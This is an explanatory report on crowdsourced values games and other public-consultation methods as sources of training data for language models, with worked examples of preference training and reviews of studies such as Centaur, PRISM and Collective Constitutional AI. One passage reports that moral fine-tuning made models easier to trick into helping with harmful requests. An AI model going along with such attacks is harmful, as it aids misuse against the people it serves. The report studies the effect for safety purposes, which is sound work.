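The game Steering Arena shows how far a leaderboard can lead players to act differently from what the game's designer expected. Soham Padia, a master's student at Northeastern University, built it on Olmo 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 published an account of the game, *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3*, in September 2026.

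Padia started with 135 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one was more "prosocial", meaning it did better on one of 15 qualities such as empathy, fairness or privacy. Because Olmo 3 is open, Padia could compare the model's internal activity on the two replies, and found a pattern associated with the more prosocial ones. Players then wrote short texts to place before the model's input, and the game ranked the texts by how strongly they shifted the model's activity towards that pattern.

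A few dozen people made roughly 600 submissions. The top 36 were all unreadable strings of word fragments, symbols and bits of code. The best entry in plain English, which told the model to answer briefly with kindness, respect and compassion, came 37th. The winner scored about 2.7 times as high. One player used a program to search for better entries, and successive submissions sometimes differed by a single token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Padia had expected thoughtful writing about values to score well, but concluded that people start optimizing for a metric as soon as it is exposed.

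The players weren't cheating, since the game rewarded high scores and they found a way to get them. They were never asked for their values, so the result is evidence only about leaderboards, but it is a useful warning for anyone planning to reward players of a values game, for instance by having an AI system grade how ethical their reasons are. Some players would soon learn to write whatever gets a good grade, and a few of them could produce a large share of the highest-scoring data.

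### Playing the villain

Some players choose the cruel option because it is cruel, perhaps to see what happens or because they were kind the last time they played. Weaver and Lewis found that behaving badly in *Fallout 3* made players feel guiltier but didn't reduce their enjoyment, so a player can enjoy a choice and still disapprove of it. Guilt may also fade with practice. According to *It's Double Edged*, people who were more familiar with the violent game in one experiment reported less guilt and more enjoyment.

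Even a few such players can distort an estimate. Suppose 10% of players always send the drone to the emptier building as a joke, while the other 90% split 70 to 30 in favour of the crowded one. The overall result is 63 to 37, and the estimated gap in worth falls from 0.85 to 0.53.

One way to estimate the number of jokers is to include scenarios where players can help without sacrificing anything. Dickinson did this by leaving one track empty in some scenarios. Only about 5% of participants ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have reduced the loss, including when the other track was empty. These participants were paid, and an anonymous public game would probably attract more mischief. A player may also fail such a test out of confusion, so a failure is a reason to examine the player's records but doesn't prove bad intent.

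The role a game assigns can also excuse a choice. In *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, 101 students played the same character in the thriller *Heavy Rain*. Beforehand, some read that he was a detective working for a victim's family, and the others read that he was the killer. The study was about guilt, but a designer could use the same method to test whether a role changes players' choices. The designer could tell some players that they command a rescue service and others only that they control a drone, then compare what the two groups choose.

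The most direct remedy is to ask players whether they stand by their choices, but the timing matters. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Yet they departed from their usual answers to the controversial pairs 12–14% of the time. Immediate confirmation can catch an accidental click, but people need more time to reconsider a judgement. The player in the privacy game who shared personal data under group pressure criticised the decision only later.

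### Checks a designer can build in

| Check | How to do it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Bring back some dilemmas in a later session, with new characters and a new layout | Wavering and carelessness | Whether a change reflects thought or fatigue |
| A no-score version | Give a random half of players no points, rankings or news of other players | Pressure from the rewards | Pressure from the wording or the missing options |
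| A later endorsement question | After a few days, show players a choice they made and ask whether an AI system should follow it | Role-play, whims and regret | Players who defend a choice to seem consistent |
| A real decision | Let some choices move real money | Answers that were easy to give because nothing was at stake | Values that people hold but fail to act on |

The repeated items need new characters because players remember who has already suffered. In the experiment with real shocks, many people switched their choice to be fair, so treating every switch as noise would have discarded a value judgement. Earlier kindness can also affect later choices, as it did in the onion soup game.

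The no-score version needs a fair number of players. With 1,000 players in each version and opinion close to evenly split, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 percentage points. Designers should test time limits separately, because removing the points and the clock together wouldn't show which had affected players' choices.

Researchers can give players a real decision without spending much. Dickinson's method, in which one randomly chosen scenario has real consequences, would also suit a game about sharing wealth, where players could divide a small donation between real charities. If their real division differed from the one they made in the game, the researcher could show them both divisions and ask which they would want an AI system to learn from.

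How much checking is worthwhile depends on how the answers will be used. Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once may be enough when people have clear preferences, or when 80–90% consistency is acceptable. For serious matters, such as who gets a kidney, they advise against basing policy on studies that never test whether answers change. That advice would apply to most of the societal choices that advocates want to put into games.

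## Turning game records into training data for a language model

A language model learns from text, so a player's choices have to be put into text before a developer can train on them. No released general-purpose language model is known to have been trained on value judgements from a public game. Some models' training data may have included the Moral Machine's public data along with the rest of the web, but no developer has announced using such data on purpose. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, usually with other kinds of data.

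### One record

This invented record comes from a rescue game.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Two buildings are on fire and the drone can reach only one in time. Twelve people are in an office and three are in a care home. |
| Options | A: fly to the office. B: fly to the care home. |
| Choice | B |
| Group | Woman, 35–49, Brazil |
| Reason | The people in the care home can't get out by themselves. |

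Suppose 100 people played this scene, and 70 chose the office while 30 chose the care home, so this player was in the minority.

Democratic AI did not have to convert its game records into another form, because its players and its trained policy both allocated coins. A language model has to write replies, and a developer could use game records to teach it in at least three ways.

### A preferred and a rejected answer

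For preference training, the developer uses the scenario as a prompt and writes each option as a reply. This player's preferred reply sends the drone to the care home, and the rejected one sends it to the office. Direct preference optimisation, the shortcut without a reward model, minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y<sub>w</sub> given x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> given x)) − log(π(y<sub>l</sub> given x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> given x))])

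- x is the prompt, y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred reply (the winner) and y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one (the loser).
- π is the probability that the model in training gives that reply to that prompt. π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training.
- Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely the training has made a reply. The loss depends only on the difference between the two.
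- β is a number the developer picks, often around 0.1. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount.
- σ turns any number z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the choice model from the first section again, with β times each logarithm as the worth of a reply.
- The minus sign and outer logarithm make the loss small when that probability is high.

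At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the care-home reply and halves that of the office reply, the difference between the logarithms is 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The other 99 players also contribute pairs, 70 of which favour the office reply. Over all 100, the loss is lowest when σ gives the office reply 0.7, which requires a difference of 0.85/β, or about 8.5. If the frozen copy gave the two replies equal odds, the trained model would favour the office by about 4,800 to 1, turning a 70 to 30 split among players into near certainty. A developer can stop training earlier, or set β to 1, which would reproduce the split exactly in this simple case, but the usual settings push the model towards the majority's answer.

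The pair also leaves out the player's group and reason, along with any answer the game didn't offer. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas: a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the problem. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. In the drone game, a compromise might be to fly to the care home while guiding the office workers to a fire exit by loudspeaker. A language model could suggest this, but training on these pairs wouldn't teach it to.

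A developer who asked a language model to write the extra options would need people, rather than models, to judge them. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested picked the added options 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41% of the time when people had. Human judges picked them 62% and 60% of the time, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different dilemmas, but the gap between the models' two rates is large.

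### A distribution of answers

The developer could instead keep the 70 to 30 split and train the model to reproduce it. If p is the model's probability of choosing the office, the loss is

loss = −[0.7 × log(p) + 0.3 × log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. An overconfident model that gave the office a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high. The developer can also keep another field of the record by putting the player's group in the prompt and training on a separate split for each group.

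*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) trained three small models to match people's answers to moral dilemmas. The average loss fell from 0.73 to 0.70 for one model, from 0.71 to 0.70 for another and from 0.74 to 0.68 for the third. These gains are modest, since a model that always gave two options equal odds would have a loss of 0.69.

Evenly split cases are hard for larger models too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas and 51,776 reader judgements from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Models came close to the readers' split when nearly all readers agreed. When readers were about evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was off by about 34 percentage points on average, often because a model kept giving the same verdict.

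Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values in models' explanations made up 82% of all the values the models mentioned, compared with 35% for the top ten in people's explanations. Prompting the models with values sampled from people's explanations improved their match with people by 64%. A game that asks players for their reasons could supply such explanations, even if the developer only wants a distribution of answers.

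However, a distribution of answers doesn't settle what the drone should do. A model that matched the players would send it to the care home at random 30% of the time, though no player voted for a random choice. Always choosing the most common answer would be a return to majority rule. Training on the distribution suits a model that gives advice better than one that acts, because advice can include the fact that people disagree.

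### A written principle

Somebody could also read many records and write down what they have in common. This scene and others like it might yield the principle "First help people who can't escape by themselves, unless far more lives are at stake elsewhere." The developer can then have a language model apply this principle to produce comparisons, as in constitutional AI, or train on the text directly.

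This route makes the most use of the player's reason, and the sentence can apply to situations that have nothing to do with fires, but it loses the numbers. "Far more" leaves out that 70 players thought twelve lives against three was already enough. The sentence is also based on a reason from the minority, and another writer might have begun with the majority's. TechEthos had the same difficulty when two summaries of its workshops had different top values.

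A team can check a draft principle by giving it to a language model along with scenes the writer never saw. If the model follows the principle and chooses the care home when most players chose the office, the writer has either misdescribed the majority's values or deliberately sided with the minority, and in the second case should say so.

Written principles have become more relevant as developers have started training on explanations of values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. A developer who trains this way could readily use the reasons players give. There is no sign that game data contributed to Anthropic's document, although members of the public have helped draft principles for a language model by other means.

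Researchers can also train a model on the reasoning behind a choice. *MoralReason* (2025) trains separate copies of a small model to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist, then tests them on scenarios not used in training. The test prompt contains little besides the scenario, so any framework the model applies must come from training. The same method could use principles drawn from players instead of frameworks from philosophy.

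### Predicting people's choices and acting on their values

The same record can also train a model to predict what a Brazilian woman in her forties would choose in the same situation. A model could become very good at this without choosing any differently when it controls the drone itself.

Centaur is the largest experiment in this kind of prediction. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned 160 psychology experiments into text. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, including the instructions, the options and every choice. The transcripts cover 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices. To make Centaur, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They calculated the loss only on the words that recorded people's responses,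 so the model learned to predict choices and not the experimenters' instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Centaur's average loss on participants kept out of the training was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it about 56%. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama did in three new situations: a familiar task with a new story, a task with an extra option, and a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of the training data.

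The Moral Machine was another of these unseen tests, and Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted its players' behaviour well. So training on tasks mostly about memory, gambling and learning helped a model predict moral choices. A team designing a game could use such a model to try out scenes on a simulated public before recruiting real people.

Centaur learned to predict whatever people did, including their memory lapses and bad bets. Putting it in charge of the drone would therefore produce typical human behaviour, when the operator presumably wants the behaviour people would endorse. Centaur also couldn't use the record's "group" field, because the transcripts generally left out details such as age. Binz and colleagues add that their participants came largely from Western, educated and rich populations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can properly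 interpret the results of such a fine-tuned model without examining its training data closely.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents models with dilemmas about reporting someone's wrongdoing and finds differences between their judgments of what is morally right, their predictions of what people would do and their own decisions. The study collected no human answers, so it doesn't show which of the three came closest to people's views, but it does show why testing only one isn't enough. A developer might train on game records, see the model's predictions improve and wrongly assume that its decisions had improved as well.

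The wording of the training prompt affects what the model learns. "What did this player choose?" trains it to predict the player's choice, while "You control the drone. What do you do?" trains it to make that choice itself. Using the second prompt is fair to the player only if she would want an AI system to follow her choice, which researchers could check by asking her later.

### Language models and the Moral Machine

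Most researchers who apply the Moral Machine to language models use its results to evaluate the models, not to train them. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* gave 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

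Even when models share people's preferences, they tend to hold them too strongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic, while people's are graded. The calculation with 70 and 30 players suggests one way this could happen, though nobody has shown that preference training is the cause. Matching the human averages more closely isn't always an improvement, because those averages include a preference for high-status characters that most players rejected when they could set a slider to equal treatment.

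Language models have more trouble reproducing differences between countries. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked whom a robot should help first, rather than whom a car should spare. The robot might tutor five failing students or two, or give a rehabilitation session to a chief executive or a homeless patient. Four models, all from before mid-2025, made 57,600 decisions in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. Their answers mostly did not match the differences between countries found in the Moral Machine data. They often chose the larger group so consistently that no difference between countries remained. Asking the models to reason first sometimes made the mismatch worse.

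Ng and Kasneci assume only that the order of the countries carries over from crashes to robots. If American players favour the larger group in a crash more than Japanese players do, they should also do so in a classroom. That's plausible, but they didn't ask people in either country about classrooms, so the models might have been closer to local opinion than the results suggest.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to correct such errors without training. For each of 20 countries, they used profiles from the World Values Survey to have a model answer as a young, a middle-aged and an older resident and as the country as a whole, then combined the answers. This brought six of the seven models they tested 10–24% closer to the country's Moral Machine results, and the smallest model 3% closer. They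 took the values from the survey and used the game only to score the combined answers.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a model on players' choices in the Moral Machine. The model is a tiny neural network with 104,000 parameters that takes as input a list of the characters in each dilemma instead of sentences. After training on more than three million choices, it predicted 77% of choices in scenarios it hadn't seen. It had learned to favour pregnant women and children, and to disfavour groups that included a criminal, an old woman or a homeless person. Goel and colleagues tested it only on more Moral Machine dilemmas. No published study appears to have trained a language model on Moral Machine answers and then tested it on anything else.

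### Training in one game and testing in another

Better evidence about transfer comes from much simpler games in which researchers chose what the model should learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players scores more by betraying the other, but both score more if both cooperate than if both betray. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, had a small language model play the game repeatedly and rewarded it for moral conduct. One version penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it according to the pair's combined score. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games of the same type, where a small table gives the scores for each pair of moves. The researchers based the rewards on moral theory, and no members of the public took part.

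Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested transfer to a task less like the training games. They worked out the best moves in three economic games for two imaginary characters, one that maximises its own payoff and one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each character's moves and reasoning, then asked both copies about driverless cars.

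Both copies approved of cars that save the greater number of people. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy one when family members might be at risk, while the moral copy gave the same answer whoever was in the car. In a simulated market with two sellers and prompts that hinted at collusion, the moral copy set lower prices than either the self-interested copy or the original GPT-4o.

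So a small, narrow set of examples can change what a model does in quite different situations, which is encouraging for values games. But each set came from a single formula and included the reasoning. Records from thousands of players would contain disagreements, mistakes and jokes, which may make it much harder for a model to learn a general lesson from them.

### From dilemmas to everyday requests

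People are more likely to ask a chatbot how a school should divide its tutoring hours, or whether to report a colleague, than which burning building to choose. A model that learned from the drone game mainly to pick the larger number might recommend tutoring ten pupils who are slightly behind over one who can't read. The principle about people who can't manage by themselves would favor the pupil who can't read, which seems closer to what this player had in mind.

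The nearest test with judgements from ordinary people is *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), which used direct preference optimisation to train four models on 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements of everyday behaviour. The trained models matched the crowd's verdict on about 69–78% of new examples, and all four improved on two English tests of moral knowledge and reasoning. But all four did worse on a Chinese test of harmlessness and became easier to trick into helping with harmful requests. On one standard set of attacks, the success rate against the smallest model rose from 26% to 38%.

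The models had got better at stating moral judgements but not at acting on them under pressure. Li and colleagues also trained the model's internal representations to group actions as people do, which cut the same success rate to 15%. They didn't compare this with preference training on an equal amount of unrelated text, so the damage may have come from narrow fine-tuning in general rather than the moral content. Either way, a developer who added game data to a model would need to repeat its safety tests.

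Comparing the routes directly would take fairly few resources. A team could train three copies of an open model on the same game records, using a different route for each, and give them all the same everyday requests. The original players could then judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them.

### How much data a developer would need

The amount of data needed depends on how wide a range of moral questions the training is meant to cover. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used 5,280 choices from 132 people, who each decided which patient should receive a kidney in 40 cases. Fine-tuning on part of this data made language models better at predicting the remaining choices, and brought the weight they gave to a patient's drinking and dependants closer to the weight people gave. A few thousand records can therefore shift a model on one narrow question. Delphi, an earlier language model,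 was trained on about 1.7 million judgements to cover everyday morality in general.

The variety of situations probably matters more than the number of decisions. The Moral Machine's 40 million decisions all concern the same nine attributes of a car crash, so another ten million would teach a model very little about tutoring or whistleblowing.

Each route would also use a fixed number of answers differently. With 100,000 answers, a designer could show 1,000 scenes to 100 players each, or 100,000 scenes to one player each. Preference training can use the second design, since every answer makes a preference pair. Training on distributions needs many answers per scene, and even 100 players give a scene's split only to within about ten percentage points. If the designer also wants separate splits for ten equal groups, each group has ten answers per scene and the margin grows to about 30 points.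 The written-principle route might need only a few hundred thoughtful reasons, plus enough choices to test the draft principles.

Pooling, which helped with the small cells in the Xbox polls, can also help when game data is sparse. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses it to estimate individual Moral Machine players' principles from a few choices each. A designer could use the same method to estimate the splits for small groups before training a language model on those splits, as long as the training data marked which ones were estimates.

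## How games compare with surveys, ratings and citizen deliberation

Developers can train an AI system on the public's value judgements without using a game. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, have trained a language model on principles that about a thousand Americans helped to write, and no public game seems to have reached that stage. To be worth using, a game therefore has to work better than several alternatives that already work, or do something they can't.

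### Value questionnaires

The oldest alternative is a list of statements. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a well-known example, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It covers 19 values, such as tradition and self-direction, with three items for each. For each item, the respondent reads a short description of someone who cares about a particular thing and marks how much they resemble that person on a scale from 1 to 6. Each mark is one data point, and the score for a value is the average of its three marks. Researchers usually subtract the person's average over all 57 items, because some people give high marks to everything. Someone who averages 5 on tradition and 4.5 overall therefore scores +0.5 on tradition.

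Questionnaires are cheap to run on good samples. The World Values Survey has questioned nationally representative samples in dozens of countries, and some researchers have fine-tuned language models on its answers. But respondents can call a value important without giving anything up for it, and a score of +0.5 for tradition does little to help a developer decide how a chatbot should answer a head teacher's question about tutoring.

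Yun and colleagues also tested whether a language model could fill in the questionnaire for people. Twenty participants texted a chatbot for a month, and the model then predicted their answers from the chats. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition.

### Ratings of model answers

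Ratings are closest to what developers already use. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. They typed a message, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each of the 68,371 data points consists of a message, a reply and a score from 1 to 100.

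The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 per person. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) is larger. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid to pick the best of four replies. Participants gave a reason for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion splits on those prompts as well as which reply won. Participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

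Before collecting the data, Zhang and colleagues checked for a fault similar to the Moral Machine's missing option. Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four replies they can choose from are secular, nobody can choose a religious one, and the data won't show that preference. In a survey of 15,000 people, the English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate replies to an everyday prompt, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four replies with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%.

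The researchers then trained models to favour a particular value, such as tradition. They used PRISM's prompts and had a language model choose the preferred replies. Models trained on the usual sets of replies did little better than the originals, while those trained on the more varied sets beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. This is good evidence that the replies on offer affect what a model learns, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from Community Alignment's human participants.

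A rating can also hide what a person meant by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 short answers that PRISM's participants wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a choice between two replies can't express. But written answers can be hard to classify consistently. Two people who separately coded a sample of them agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49.

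### Principles drafted by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, each of which is one data point, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

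The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement by how well it did in both:

consensus score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only 65% of the smaller group does. About 88% of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.65, below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in each group has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74 and is included. This scoring protects a minority far better than the Moral Machine's averaged weights did. But it also excludes disputed statements, so the process mostly avoids the disagreements that a values game presents to its players.

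Huang and colleagues rewrote the surviving statements as instructions and fine-tuned one model on them and another on Anthropic's own principles of the time, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's were, probably because it more often gave no opinion. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

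OpenAI has since tried combining ratings with principles. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same replies using the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

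OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The proposals also affect training only indirectly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change in its wording may not measurably change a model.

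In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria the same participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 of them, covering 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion is that the response should make a clear moral objection, and another is that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

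In a test of the criteria, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. They therefore describe a group's preferences considerably better than an individual's, and a game that estimates values from play might well show the same pattern.

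### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's method begins with an interview. The participant picks one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider. A language model asks follow-up questions about what the participant pays attention to in such situations, or about someone they admire. It then writes a "values card", which the participant can edit. When Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with a slogan.

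Participants then read short stories about people who move from one value to another, and say whether each person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The 500 participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values joined by 100 arrows.

The software finds the winning values using PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, in which support passes along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. The researchers looked at the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking based only on direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, but the result concerns one value on one subject.

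The stories are the weakest part, because a language model writes them and a persuasive story could sway people's judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues explain how a developer could train a model on the graph, but they left the training to future work.

### Citizens' assemblies and public budgets

The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members and a chair, and met over five weekends. It recommended changing the constitution, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

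One data point from an assembly is a recommendation with its vote count and the arguments behind it. Developers could easily turn these recommendations into written principles, but none seem to have trained a language model on them. An assembly of a hundred people also produces few recommendations, and it can't meet for every kind of question a chatbot gets.

In a participatory value evaluation, a method from Delft University of Technology, citizens divide a limited public budget. Each person sees a list of projects with their costs and expected effects, chooses a combination that fits the budget, and can explain the choice. In 2020 about 30,000 Dutch people took part in one to advise on which lockdown measures to relax, with a limit on the extra pressure on health care instead of a budget.

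Each data point is the whole combination of projects a person chooses. Suppose the budget is €100 million and there are three projects: flood defences for €60 million, home insulation for €50 million and a clinic for €40 million. Flood defences and insulation together exceed the budget, which leaves six possible combinations, including buying nothing. Someone who picks insulation and the clinic has turned down flood defences and the clinic, which would also have fit the budget. The choice model from the first section can treat each combination as an option and estimate what each project is worth to people.

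This is nearly a game. The main difference is that the effects are listed in advance, whereas the player of a game such as Democratic AI's also has to deal with what happens next. As with the assemblies, no language model appears to have been trained on the results.

### The methods side by side

The table uses the best-documented example of each kind of game. A dash means that there is no measurement to report.

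| Method | Reach | Sample | Reasons recorded | Trade-offs shown | Cost per person | Fit with training | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma game (Moral Machine) | Millions | Volunteers, mostly young men | No | Yes, between two outcomes | – | Choices become comparisons, all about crashes | – |
| Investment game (Democratic AI) | Thousands | Paid online panel | Ratings after the vote | Yes, with real money | Up to £8 | Trained a policy that divides coins | New players voted on the rule |
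| Behaviour game (onion soup) | 300 | Paid online panel | No | Yes, own soup or helping | About $2 | Trained small game-playing agents | – |
| Discussion game (TechEthos) | 331 | People who signed up | Yes | Yes, through tokens | About 4 hours of time | Comments could become principles | – |
| Value questionnaire | Tens of thousands | Can be random | No | Hardly | – | Scores are far from a chatbot's replies | – |
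| Ratings (PRISM) | 1,500 | 75 countries, English only | Once per conversation | No | About £10.50 | Direct | – |
| Ratings (Community Alignment) | 3,603 | Five countries, partly balanced | For 44% of comparisons | No | $28–90 an hour | Direct | – |
| Public principles (Collective Constitutional AI) | 1,002 | Matched to US adults | No | No | – | Trained a language model | Below the moral graph in one test |
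| Public rankings (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | 19 countries, must read English | Yes | No | – | Through changes to the Model Spec | – |
| Moral graph | 500 | Matched to US adults | Yes | Partly, through balancing values | – | Proposed | 89% thought the result fair |
| Citizens' assembly | About 100 | Random invitations, then matching | Yes | Yes | – | Recommendations could become principles | – for AI |
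| Participatory value evaluation | Up to 30,000 | Varies | Yes, if people write them | Yes, through the budget | – | Choices could become comparisons | – for AI |

The costs cover only payments to participants. Building a game or running an assembly costs far more than that, so these figures can't show which method is cheapest. The gaps under legitimacy matter most, because public acceptance is one of the main reasons for consulting the public.

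### Experiments on gamified surveys

The most direct experiments compare plain surveys with surveys that have game elements added. *A Review of Issues in Gamified Surveys*, by Keusch and Zhang, found that in most early studies people rated the gamified versions as more fun, interesting or satisfying. The effects on people's behaviour, such as whether they finished, skipped questions or answered carelessly, were much less clear.

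In some experiments, gamified surveys had lower response or completion rates than other versions. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) cites one experiment in which the response rate was 70% for the gamified survey and 86% for the plain one. In another, 72% completed the gamified version and 93% completed the others, so the dropout rate was four times as high for the gamified version (28% against 7%). If the people who leave are mainly those who dislike games, the remaining sample is less representative as well as smaller.

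Aubert and colleagues ran their own experiment on wastewater policy with 785 German-speaking Swiss people, matched to the population by age and gender. In the plain version, respondents weighed ten objectives against each other. In the gamified version, they did much the same task while playing a candidate for mayor of a town called New Waterton, where a journalist wanted their views and citizens challenged them in a bar. Half the respondents in each version also had to resolve inconsistencies between their answers.

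The game made the survey feel more playful and sociable, but it also increased dropout. The consistency check increased dropout too, so *Elementary Trolleyology*, a dilemma game meant to show players where they contradict themselves, may have the same problem. All the effects were small, and Aubert and colleagues call gamification for such decisions "questionable". The survey took 45 to 60 minutes, so a five-minute game might do better. An earlier Swiss trial, *Eliciting Citizens’ Preferences to Support Decision-Making about Wastewater Management*, also found a smaller effect than expected, although participants learned some facts and formed preferences.

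In *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik defends making surveys enjoyable, arguing that bored participants threaten data quality far more than gamification does. That may be true of the participants who stay, but it doesn't help if a game makes more people quit.

These experiments also provide little evidence about a full values game. The New Waterton story ends when the player wins the election, so the player never sees the results of their decisions about the town's sewers. The added elements mostly change how a questionnaire is presented, so the results don't show how people respond when their choices have consequences.

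### The same people, two methods

Giving the same people a game and another method would show whether the two produce the same answers. A few studies have partly done this. For example, the Moral Machine also used sliders, and the answers clearly conflicted with those from its dilemmas only on status. Players of *Fallout 3* and the privacy role-play also answered questionnaires. The published accounts of the Moral Machine, Democratic AI and the onion soup game don't seem to include any comparison with ratings of AI answers or with a citizens' assembly.

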